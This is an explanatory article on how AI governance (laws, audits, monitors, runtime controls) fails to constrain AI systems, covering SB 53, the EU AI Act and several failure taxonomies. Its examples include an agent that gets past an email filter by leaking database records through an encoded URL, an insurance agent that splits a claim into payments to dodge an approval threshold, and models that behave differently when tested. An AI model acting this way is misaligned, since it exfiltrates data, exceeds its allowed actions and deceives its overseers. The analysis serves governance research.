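# How formal AI governance can fail to constrain AI systems

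## What does it mean for governance to constrain an AI system?

AI governance is the laws, standards, company policies and technical safeguards through which governments and organisations try to direct how artificial intelligence is built and used. It grew quickly in the 2020s. The European Union adopted a general AI law in 2024, California passed one for the most advanced models in 2025, and many companies set up ethics committees, review procedures and regular audits. These measures can exist without changing what an AI system does.

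*Formal governance* means the laws, standards, policies, roles, audits and technical controls that are officially in place for an AI system. *Effective control* means the actual power to change, limit or stop what the system does. A company can have extensive formal governance and very little effective control. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, draws nearly the same distinction, between "governance formalisation" and "governance control". Frimpong also proposes, but does not test, the hypothesis that organisations may lose control as regulation grows, because authority scatters across departments and shifts to outside vendors.

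A *governance measure* is any single law, policy, audit, reviewer or technical control that is supposed to limit a system. The main kinds are these:

- A statute is a law that a legislature passes, usually with penalties for breaking it.
- A technical standard is a detailed specification, normally from a standards body, of how to build, test or manage a system.
- A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.
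- An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against set criteria, ideally by an outsider.
- A human reviewer is a person whose job is to check, correct or stop a system's outputs or actions.
- A runtime control is software outside the model that allows or blocks an action at the moment the system attempts it.

A measure constrains an AI system only if the system would have behaved differently without it. This is a stricter standard than compliance. If a developer already tests every model for its ability to help build weapons, a new law requiring such tests changes nothing about its models, even though the developer complies fully. Conversely, a company may drop a risky feature at the design stage because a law is coming, in which case the law has an effect without any regulator acting. Counting fines or interventions would therefore be a misleading way to measure constraint.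 Nobody can observe how a system would have behaved without the measure, which is a large part of why the evidence in this field is hard to interpret.

### What two AI laws require

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks, such as an incident in which a model helps make a weapon or escapes its developer's control and more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state's Office of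 Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who raise safety concerns. A violation can cost up to $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

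SB 53 leaves most of the framework's content to the developer. A company must describe how it defines a dangerous level of capability, but the law does not define that level. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues point out in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that the law also creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily. The law should therefore be compared with a world of voluntary frameworks, to which it mainly adds a legal duty to follow them, some standard reporting, and a penalty.

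The European Union's AI Act is much broader and sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, among them social scoring and, from December 2026, "nudification" apps. High-risk systems, such as software that scores loan applicants or sorts CVs, will need risk management, suitable training data, technical documentation, automatic logs and human oversight. Separate rules require providers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlies chatbots, to document their models and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission has been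 able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. An amending regulation, in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. One reason was a shortage of technical standards. Under the Act, a company that meets official European standards is presumed to comply with the law, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing since updated, reports that by October 2026 they had published one of the standards and were still developing the rest. A statute can therefore be in force while its most detailed requirements depend on standards that other bodies have not finished.

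### Decoupling

The idea that an organisation's work may not follow its rules long predates AI governance. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) distinguished an organisation's formal structure, meaning its offices, programmes and policies, from what its people do day to day. Earlier theorists had mostly assumed that organisations build formal structure because it coordinates work efficiently. The paper argued that they often build it because laws, professions and public opinion treat it as something a proper organisation has. The structure brings legitimacy and resources whether or not it helps coordinate the work.

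General rules may not fit particular cases. A mandated curriculum, for example, may not suit a school's pupils. Managers who enforced the rule closely would mostly produce a public record of how badly it fits, and managers who openly rejected it would lose the support that came with it. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations respond by *decoupling*: they keep the formal structure, let the work diverge from it, and avoid examining the results closely. In their account, hospitals "treat, not cure, patients", and try to ignore data on cure rates. Inspection continues as a ceremony, and accrediting agencies and boards of trustees take part because they find it easier to accept credentials at face value than to inspect.

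None of this requires bad faith. Meyer and Rowan called the confidence that such ceremonies produce "in no way fraudulent", because committed staff often make things work informally behind the official structure. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational companies and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Some of this decoupling was intentional and some emerged without a plan. A gap between an AI company's policy and its conduct is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that anyone set out to deceive.

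Meyer and Rowan expected more decoupling where output is hard to judge, as in schools or research units. Appearances matter more to an organization's survival there, they thought, whereas efficiency tends to decide who survives when customers can easily judge the product. Many goals of AI governance, such as fair treatment across thousands of decisions or the avoidance of a rare disaster, look similarly hard to judge.

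For decades, researchers studied decoupling mainly as a failure to follow rules. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this focus had obscured a more common and more consequential gap, in which people follow the rules but don't achieve the intended result. They called the first gap *policy–practice decoupling* and the second *means–ends decoupling*. An AI developer that promises to test every model and then releases one untested shows policy–practice decoupling. Means–ends decoupling occurs when the developer does test every model, but with a test that cannot detect the danger. Bromley and Powell expected means–ends decoupling to make even honest organisations more complicated, keep them endlessly reforming themselves and divert resources from their core goals.

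Making rules easier to enforce can make them worse at achieving their purpose. Wijen (2014) argues this in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* about sustainability standards, the schemes behind labels on timber, fish and coffee. To stop firms from adopting a standard in name only, its designers write concrete, uniform rules and attach strong incentives. Such rules are easy to check, but they work poorly when local conditions vary and causes are tangled, and they leave firms little room to pursue the goal in a way that suits their circumstances. Wijen's argument is conceptual, and studies of these standards disagree, with some finding real benefits and others finding none or even harm. Still, anyone who writes an AI audit rule seems likely to face the same trade-off, since a precise formula is easy to verify but may have little to do with the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

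*Symbolic compliance* means adopting visible procedures that satisfy a rule without changing the conduct the rule targets. Frimpong's examples include advisory committees with no veto and ethical principles with no enforcement. An organisation can do this without breaking any law, and courts and regulators may come to accept the procedures as proof of compliance.

How common this is among AI companies is hard to establish. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI products. It found that awareness of responsible AI had grown, the work had become more professional and routine, and toolkits and guidelines had spread, but practitioners still lacked training, organisational support and tools that fitted their daily work. This is at least consistent with formal governance growing faster than effective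 control. However, 106 of the studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the literature offers much better evidence of what practitioners report than of whether their AI systems changed as a result.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is closely related to means–ends decoupling. The law is that when people turn a measure into a target, it stops measuring well. A measure tracks the thing people care about only while nobody has a reason to change one without the other.

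A proposal from November 2026 shows how this can arise in AI governance. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that AI developers pace their progress by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. Developers would adopt common limits, based on this score and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The score reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. It leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the score an excellent research tool, but one with drawbacks as the basis for a limit. (Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, and wants to collaborate on shared measures.)

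A developer close to the limit could get around it by putting its effort into the later stage. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much capability could still improve this way, using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the figure carried over to the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from given, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The developers of these models had no cap to get around, so under a real cap, capability at a given perplexity would probably rise faster.

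### Five tests of a measure

Researchers have published several schemes for classifying governance failures, but five plain questions are enough to find where most measures break down.

1. *Does the measure reach the system?* A duty that starts at a certain amount of training computation does nothing about a model below it.
2. *Does it demand anything?* A promise to "take fairness seriously" is compatible with almost any conduct.
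3. *Would a check reveal a breach?* If auditors see only the documents a company chooses to show them, a breach can stay out of sight.
4. *Can someone or something stop the system?* A reviewer who notices an error needs the authority, the time and the technical means to act on it.
5. *Does a breach have consequences?* If breaking a rule costs nothing, keeping it is a matter of goodwill.

Some measures can constrain an AI system without passing all five tests. A runtime control that blocks a forbidden payment works without the threat of a fine. A heavy penalty can change how a company designs a system, even if nobody can interrupt the system later. But most organisations rely on people to notice a problem and then act on it, and failing a single test can be enough to stop that arrangement from working.

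A hypothetical bank decides loan applications with a model it rents from a software company. The bank's policy names the model and requires that the refusal rate in any district be no more than five percentage points above the rate for applicants with similar incomes elsewhere. A committee of senior staff reviews the model every month, and an outside firm audits 10,000 decisions each year. This year the auditors find a district where the gap is 14 points. The committee records the breach and informs the board, the bank compensates the applicants, and the managers responsible lose their bonuses.

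The arrangement fails the fourth test, though it would satisfy an examiner with a checklist. The policy applies to the model and sets a definite requirement, the audit found the breach, and the breach cost people money. But the model runs on the software company's servers, the bank has no contractual right to alter or suspend it for another three years, and the bank has closed the department that used to assess loans by hand. The committee can only review and recommend. The next morning, the model rejects the same kinds of applicant in the same district, as it would have done with no policy, committee or audit.

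The bank shows both kinds of decoupling. Its refusals broke its own five-point limit, which is policy–practice decoupling. The monthly reviews and the yearly audit took place as planned but did not bring the refusals back within the limit, which is means–ends decoupling. With small changes to the example, governance would have failed at a different point. If the policy had covered only software the bank wrote itself, it would not have applied to the model. If the auditors had checked only that the committee met every month, nobody would know about the 14 points.

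Credit scoring is one of the AI Act's high-risk uses, and Article 14 addresses this weakness. The amended text, in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, requires providers to supply such systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse an output and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. The software company would have to build in these controls from December 2027. The bank would still need someone with the authority to stop the system and another way to decide on loans when it is stopped.

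## How have governance failures been classified?

Since late 2024, researchers have published at least six schemes for classifying governance failures. The schemes differ in what they classify. For example, one compares what a system can do with what its rules cover, while another rates entire regulatory regimes. The same failure can therefore have different names in two schemes without either scheme being wrong.

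Related research classifies AI incidents, which are events where an AI system caused harm or, on some definitions, could have. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the key difference between incident taxonomies is whether they record why an incident occurred or what harm it caused. Schemes for classifying governance failures are mostly meant to record why a failure occurred, which is probably harder to do consistently than recording the harm.

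### Gaps in what the rules cover

McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, draws two boundaries around an AI system. One encloses everything the system can do, given its tools and connections. The other encloses everything that governance covers, through written rules, technical checks and monitoring. Different teams usually maintain the two on different timetables, so they rarely coincide. Laying one over the other gives three regions:

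- *Governed capability* is what the system can do and governance covers.
- *Ungoverned capability* is what the system can do and governance does not cover.
- *Governance theatre* is made up of policies about things the system cannot do.

McCann illustrates the regions with an *AI agent*, an AI system that takes actions through software tools, often many in a row, without approval for each step. This agent can send email, query a database and browse the web. Its owner has installed a filter that checks outgoing email for sensitive information. The agent finds that it can pull sensitive records from the database, encode them in a web address and open that address in the browser. This sends the records outside the organisation, and the filter does not check them because the agent sent no email. The browsing route is ungoverned capability. The filter's check for credit card numbers in email subject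 lines is theatre, because the agent has no access to credit card data.

The natural response to such a leak is to add another filter. McCann argues that each new layer shrinks the gap only slightly, by covering a little more of what the system can do, and enlarges the theatre by adding rules about things it cannot do. Agents make the gap harder to close because they combine tools in sequences that nobody listed in advance, whereas an ordinary web server gains new abilities only when someone updates its code. McCann proposes building systems in which every action must pass through a single checkpoint, and supports this with a 1953 theorem about the limits of checking programs. McCann is affiliated with Mashin, which sells controls of this kind, and so has an interest in the conclusion that filters and monitors are not enough.

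One calculation in the paper may make the gap look worse than it is. McCann calculates that if a monitor covers 99% of the routes by which an agent can act, the chance that at least one of *n* actions escapes it is 1 − 0.99^*n*. That comes to 63% after 100 actions and nearly 100% after 1,000. This treats each action as having an independent 1% chance of escaping, but real agents tend to reuse a few routes. If an agent only sends email, either all of its actions escape the monitor or none do, depending on whether the monitor covers email. However, an attacker who is looking for the uncovered 1% may find it on the first attempt.

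The scheme deals only with actions. A hiring model that ranks women lower than equally qualified men has not called a forbidden tool or sent data anywhere, so its fault lies outside all three regions. The regions also do not distinguish good policies from bad ones. McCann acknowledges that a system with perfect coverage and a bad policy "faithfully executes the bad policy". The theatre label can be unfair too, because some rules about missing capabilities prepare for capabilities that the owner expects to add. The credit card check, for example, would become useful if someone connected the agent to a payments database.

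McCann's comparison also depends on the organisation knowing which systems it has. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) focuses more on *shadow AI*, its term for AI tools that employees use without their organisation's knowledge. In 2023, for example, the UK Cabinet Office warned civil servants not to put sensitive official data into generative AI tools, but many were already using them for drafting and correspondence.

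One typology of failed cybersecurity governance in public bodies lists ten causes. The fundamental cause in this typology is *speed asymmetry*. An employee can adopt a new AI tool in minutes, whereas a government rule takes months or years, and the delay makes every other cause more damaging. Another cause is the *governance vacuum*, in which the IT, security, legal and procurement departments each have a defined mandate, but none covers employees' use of AI tools. Other causes include purchasing rules that ignore AI risks, AI decisions that nobody can explain, and *alert fatigue*, where security staff miss real threats among false alarms.

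Salahuddin and colleagues also compared the ten causes with the text of five widely used frameworks for security, IT and AI governance. They found no provision on shadow AI in any of them. In their summary, they describe the governance vacuum as unaddressed by all five frameworks, but they rate each framework as partially covering it. Their typology is limited to cybersecurity, so it covers an unfair benefits decision mainly as a failure of explanation and appeal.

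### When added governance weakens control

Frimpong's governance inversion hypothesis makes a stronger claim than decoupling does, because it treats the growth of formal structure as itself a cause of lost control. Frimpong proposes four mechanisms, each with a proposition that researchers could in principle test:

- *Fragmented authority.* As regulatory pressure increases, organisations build more formal AI governance, and authority over AI systems becomes less concentrated.
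- *Symbolic expansion.* Regulatory pressure produces more visible governance structures without a proportionate gain in control.
- *Control passing to vendors.* The more an organisation relies on outside AI systems, the less its power over them matches its responsibility for their results.
- *Paralysis.* As procedures pile up, organisations intervene more slowly and less coherently.

A fifth proposition predicts inversion where an organisation has a lot of formal governance but has not concentrated authority to match. A sixth predicts a stronger effect where the AI is complex, the organisation depends heavily on vendors and its internal authority is weak.

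Nobody has tested these propositions, and Frimpong calls them exploratory. The paper lists signs to look for, such as duplicated oversight functions, unclear veto powers, slow escalation and limited rights to audit a vendor. Finding these signs would show that an organisation has weak control, but not that regulation caused it. A hospital may rent diagnostic software because it cannot build its own, and it would have no more control over that software in an unregulated market. A test would have to compare similar organisations under lighter and heavier rules, or the same organisations before and after a rule was introduced. Frimpong suggests comparing sectors such as banking and healthcare, but these differ in many ways besides their regulation.

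The last two propositions are also close to circular. In both, weak authority makes a loss of control more likely, but weak authority over an AI system is very nearly what a loss of control means. The first and fourth look the most testable, since a researcher could count the people who must agree before a system is switched off and time how long they take.

Inversion is one of several ways governance might backfire. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, list eight "governance traps" and a way out of each. Their book is mainly about data, with India as its central case, and they present the list as their own synthesis. In several of the traps, governance fails to constrain anything. In *compliance theatre*, audits pass while the harm continues. The *measurement trap* is counting policies written and training sessions delivered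 instead of results. The *consent trap* is treating a meaningless click on "I agree" as sufficient protection, and the *fragmentation trap* is adding regulators until none is accountable.

The other four traps concern governance that constrains the wrong people or does too much. Uniform rules cost small firms proportionately more than large ones. Severe penalties combined with unclear rules can lead companies to avoid uses that the regulator would have allowed. Requirements to keep data within a country can raise costs for everyone without a matching benefit, and governments can use protective infrastructure for surveillance. This scheme covers the harm done by working rules more fully than any other scheme here.

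### Where a failure begins, and how whole regimes perform

*Navigating AI Compliance* (Tkeshelashvili and Saade, 2024), a report for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, draws three categories of failure from eleven historical cases in other industries, ranging from nuclear power to cryptocurrency. An *institutional failure* occurs when executives do not commit to compliance or do not set up the policies and structures it needs. A *procedural failure* is a mismatch between an organisation's policies and the procedures and training meant to carry them out. A *performance failure* occurs when an employee does not follow an established process, or an automated system does not work as intended.

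The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, once the third largest in the world, collapsed in November 2022 and has been classified as an institutional failure. It had no board of directors, so nobody checked its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, who spent customers' money on investments, donations and personal use. More than 100 related companies made the flow of money hard for outsiders to follow.

Their main example of a performance failure is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, when the cybersecurity company sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled more than 7,000 flights over five days. CrowdStrike had a testing process with automated and manual checks, but it appears to have checked this update less rigorously. Earlier successes had given it confidence in the process.

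FTX had hardly any formal governance, so its collapse mostly shows what can happen without it. CrowdStrike had checks in place but they missed the fault, which is much closer to the problem of governance that exists but does not constrain. The three categories do not capture this difference. They also fit poorly with means–ends decoupling, in which an organisation follows its policies, procedures and instructions but still misses the goal.

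Tkeshelashvili and Saade chose some of the most consequential failures they could find. These cases show how things go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often. Many companies may have had the same weaknesses as CrowdStrike without suffering an outage, and a study of disasters would not include them.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, avoids part of this problem by rating governance arrangements whether or not they have failed. The ratings cover six dimensions taken from political theory:

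- *Legitimacy*: does the arrangement give public reasons that the people under it could accept?
- *Accountability*: can an independent body see what happened, demand an explanation and impose consequences?
- *Corrigibility*: can an outside authority correct or halt the AI system?
- *Non-domination*: can affected people effectively contest decisions?
- *Subsidiarity*: does authority sit at the level where it works best?
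- *Institutional resilience*: does the arrangement keep working under stress?

Six governance arrangements were each rated strong, adequate, strained or failing on six dimensions. The US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of AI medical devices had the best ratings, with only one dimension strained. It was rated strong on corrigibility, partly because the agency can recall a product. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models before release, was rated failing on corrigibility because it cannot require a developer to change a model or hold it back. AI companies' voluntary commitments had the worst ratings, failing on four of the six dimensions.

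Rost considered whether governance comes under more strain as AI systems become more capable than their overseers. The worst-rated arrangement governs the most capable systems, but it is also the one with no legal force, and Rost accepts that six cases cannot separate these explanations. Such ratings also average over a lot of detail. A regime with strong recall powers may still include an audit that misses everything, and a single rating of "strong" would hide that failure.

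The paper is more specific about why overseers lack the information they need. Where the obstacle is a trade secret, as with the sentencing software some US courts use, forcing the company to disclose its method would mostly solve the problem. But if a model can recognise a test and behave differently during it, even an evaluator with full access to the model may not know how it will act once in use.

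### The schemes compared

The table below shows how each scheme would classify a failure at each of the five tests of a governance measure. A dash means the scheme has no clear category for that failure. Some placements are debatable.

| Scheme | What it sorts | Does the measure reach the system? | Does it demand anything? | Would a check reveal a breach? | Can someone or something stop the system? | Does a breach have consequences? |
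|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCann | What a system can do, against what governance covers | Ungoverned capability | Governance theatre | – | – | – |
| Salahuddin and colleagues | Causes of failed cybersecurity governance in public bodies | Shadow AI, speed asymmetry | Missing purchasing rules | Alert fatigue, unexplained decisions | – | Governance vacuum |
| Frimpong | Ways added governance could weaken control | – | Symbolic expansion | Control passing to vendors | Fragmented authority, control passing to vendors, paralysis | – |
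| Darapaneni and colleagues | Ways data governance can backfire | – | Consent trap | Compliance theatre, measurement trap | – | Fragmentation trap |
| Tkeshelashvili and Saade | Where a compliance failure began | – | Institutional failure | Institutional failure | – | – |
| Rost | The quality of whole regimes | – | – | Accountability | Corrigibility, non-domination | Accountability |

No scheme covers all five tests. Most address empty requirements and weak checks, but only two have a clear category for systems that a rule never reached, and only two for systems that nobody can stop. McCann has a dash under stopping, even though the paper recommends a checkpoint that can block any action, because its boundary of what governance covers includes monitoring. An action that a monitor merely records would therefore count as governed. McCann argues later in the paper that observation is not governance,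 but the three regions do not reflect this.

Some categories do not fit in the table. A performance failure, for instance, is often the breach itself, whereas the five tests identify weaknesses in the measure that should have prevented or caught it. The tests also cover only whether a measure constrains a system, not whether the constraint is desirable, so a rule can pass all five and still be illegitimate or drive small firms out of business.

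### One incident, three diagnoses

A hypothetical travel insurer uses an AI agent to settle claims. Its written policy requires an employee to approve any claim above $5,000, but the software that enforces the policy blocks only individual payments above that amount. One Monday, a claims handler notices that the agent has settled a $12,000 claim in three payments of $4,000. She reports it to the compliance department, which refers her to IT. IT refers her to the vendor, and the legal department asks everyone to wait for its opinion. By Friday, the agent has settled another 60 large claims the same way.

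In McCann's terms, this is ungoverned capability. The control covered single payments, but the agent could make several in a row. The remedy is to check the total paid on each claim.

Under Frimpong's scheme, this looks like a case of fragmented authority and paralysis, because three departments had some part in overseeing the agent and none of them paused it. The remedy is to give one person the power to switch the agent off. The case might also be an example of governance inversion if the departments multiplied because of AI regulation, but not if the insurer was already this disorganised decades before.

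In Tkeshelashvili and Saade's classification, the incident fits best as a procedural failure, because the policy refers to claims while the procedure checks payments. It could also be a performance failure, since an automated system did not work as intended. If the executives had never made anyone responsible for the agent, it would also be an institutional failure.

These diagnoses partly explain different things. The gap in the software explains how the first $12,000 went out, and the confusion between departments explains why 60 more claims followed. An insurer with enough money could fix both. But a researcher looking for the most common cause of governance failure would have to record a cause for this case, and the answer would depend on the classification scheme.

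The incident also exposes an ambiguity in McCann's regions. Governance in that scheme includes both written rules and technical checks. The insurer's written rule covered the $12,000 claim but its software did not, so analysts could reasonably put the split payments in either the governed or the ungoverned region.

### Would two people classify a failure in the same way?

Most of the schemes allow one failure to fall into several categories. Tkeshelashvili and Saade state that their categories are "not mutually exclusive", and they list the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as both a procedural and a performance failure. Frimpong describes the four mechanisms as interconnected. Salahuddin and colleagues kept only causes with distinct mechanisms, yet they attribute breaches of data-location laws, which they count as a separate cause, largely to shadow AI. McCann's regions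 are the exception, at least in principle, because each is defined by whether a system can do something and whether governance covers it.

Overlap seems to be common in real failures too. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) divide the governance of AI agents into four layers: the single agent, groups of interacting agents, the people who supervise them, and the operation of a whole fleet. They mapped documented failures of agents in commercial use to these layers and found that 82% involved more than one. They conclude that failures spread from layer to layer, but the figure could also mean that the layers are defined so loosely that almost any serious failure seems to involve several. Either way, a table that assigned each failure a single cause would be misleading.

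If categories overlap, it becomes more important to know whether different people would apply them the same way. We have little direct evidence on this for the six governance schemes. One analyst made all 36 of Rost's ratings and names testing with independent raters as the most important next step. Neither Salahuddin and colleagues nor Frimpong coded cases. The best available evidence comes from studies of AI incidents, and it is mixed.

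*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children and AI. Two coders independently classified a random sample of 150. Their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm, but only moderate on the *failure mode*, or how the system failed. Agreement on failure modes fell below the usual threshold of 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement), so the paper treats every finding that depends on them as provisional. This is discouraging for schemes for classifying governance failures, because they also try to classify how something failed and often need information about an organisation's inner workings that no public record contains.

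Coders agree more reliably when a category refers to something visible. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies how organisations and authorities respond to AI incidents, and reports coder agreement for each category using Cohen's kappa. This score corrects for chance, so 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.875 for changes to a board's structure or oversight. It was only 0.212 for protections against conflicts of interest, even though the two coders agreed on 98% of the 300 records, because almost all of that agreement was on records where the category plainly did not apply. Both coders used the label on one record, and on seven others only one of them did. Rare types of failure would present the same difficulty, since a high percentage of agreement can hide disagreement about the few records where a category might apply.

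*Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which sorts failures in the measurement of AI systems into six classes, reports the highest agreement score, but from the smallest test. The author and an outside engineer independently labelled 20 incidents and agreed on every one. The paper presents this as strong evidence that the classes are unambiguous. However, perfect agreement on 20 incidents is statistically compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 83%, and the sample contained no incidents from one of the six classes. The classes are also narrower than any in the governance schemes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 451 records of failures and attacks involving AI agents, reports no agreement score because its reviewer could see the existing labels.

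A useful scheme would help someone predict which failures will recur or which remedy will work, but the six schemes have not yet been tested on this. Frimpong's propositions, Salahuddin and colleagues' typology and the eight governance traps are based on reading and argument. Tkeshelashvili and Saade derived their categories from their eleven cases, so those cases cannot be used to test the categories independently.

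Rost has done the most to make a classification scheme testable. The paper states its rating criteria, marks borderline ratings and describes findings that would count against it. One would be a highly capable AI system whose overseers faced no obstacle more serious than trade secrecy. Another would be a governance regime for such a system in which accountability and corrigibility stayed strong.

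## Can a rule miss the systems it was written for?

A *coverage gap* is a system, activity or stage of development that a rule was meant to cover but doesn't. Sometimes the cause is only a delay, as with the EU's postponed duties for high-risk systems. More often, the cause is how the rule identifies its targets. For example, California's SB 53 applies to models whose training runs exceed a certain size, and its main public reporting duty applies when a model is released. Many rules for government AI apply only to tools that an agency has listed.

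### Compute thresholds

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation, counted in operations such as additions and multiplications, above which a legal duty applies. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations and California's is 10^26. The usual estimate for a training run is:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words that it learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only these *active* parameters.

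Take a model with 200 billion active parameters (2 × 10^11) and 30 trillion training tokens (3 × 10^13):

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This is more than three times the EU's threshold but only about a third of California's. To reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations, the developer would have to train the same model on about 83 trillion tokens.

The formula covers only the first stage of training, but California's definition also counts any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer. A model that starts below the threshold can therefore cross it later. In this example, the later training would have to use 6.4 × 10^25 operations to reach the threshold, nearly twice as much as the original run.

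Anthropic's own figures show that a threshold of 10^26 operations can miss very capable models. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification from Anthropic that its figures include reinforcement learning and other later training. These models therefore fall below the threshold even under California's broad way of counting.

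Anthropic's strongest models may still be above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, noted that the statement covers only "most" Claude models, so the Mythos and Fable models could have exceeded the threshold. Nesov guesses that the models below it include several versions of Opus, another Claude line.

### What the threshold decides

How much this gap matters depends on whether the law's duties attach to the developer or to the model. If they attached to the developer, one model above the threshold would bring in everything else the company makes. California's law mostly does not work this way. A company becomes a *frontier developer* once it starts training a model with which it intends to pass 10^26 operations, and a *large frontier developer* if its yearly revenue is also above $500 million. But the duties themselves concern only frontier models, as the statute's text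 in AGORA makes clear:

| Duty | Who has it | Which models it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Their frontier models |
| Publish a basic report at release | All frontier developers | New or substantially modified frontier models |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to that report | Large frontier developers | New or substantially modified frontier models |
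| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Their frontier models |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Their frontier models |

A large frontier developer could train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and not have to report on it to California. If that model caused a serious incident, the law would encourage but not require the company to report it. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also refers only to frontier models. The company may well test and document the smaller model anyway, as the largest developers did before the law existed, but it could probably stop without breaking the law.

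The definition may also miss a small model trained on a large model's answers. Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10^26 operations and keeps it for internal use. It then uses that model's answers to train a smaller one, which takes 4 × 10^25 operations, and sells access to the smaller model. The large model needs no release report because the company never releases it. The smaller model may have much of the same ability, but it is below the threshold unless the computation behind the large model's answers also counts. California's definition does not mention computation used to produce training data, whereas a recital in the EU's AI Act counts the generation of synthetic data towards the total.

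The EU's threshold is also less rigid. A provider can argue that a model above 10^25 operations poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A Claude model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would face extra duties in Europe but none of the California duties in the table.

SB 53 is largely meant to produce information, which makes its gaps harder to notice. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench bad policies if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. The law is supposed to help by making companies disclose what they know about the risks. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, the state loses some of the evidence that might have shown that the threshold was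 too high. The report lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape California's approach for years. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so mistakes in California's definitions could spread.

### Should California lower its threshold?

Compute thresholds have advantages. A developer can estimate how much computation a training run will take before starting it, and so know whether the law will apply. Tests of what a model can do come later, and their results depend on how hard the testers try. Computation can also be calculated from the hardware. If 20,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% of that speed for 60 days, they perform about 4.1 × 10^25 operations. An inspector with access to the company's records could compare this figure with the one from the formula.

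Outsiders without such access estimate training computation much less accurately, as the overestimates for Claude show, so they can't easily verify whether a model crosses a compute threshold. The formula requires the number of active parameters and tokens, which companies often keep secret, and the hardware method requires knowing how long the chips ran and what they were running.

A high threshold also spares small firms. The California legislature wanted to follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But it acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

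When the law passed, some lawyers worried more that it would cover too much than too little. The law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), expected that cheaper computing and continued investment could push more models over the threshold and bring in more developers. That may still happen, but developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, which can put capable models below the threshold.

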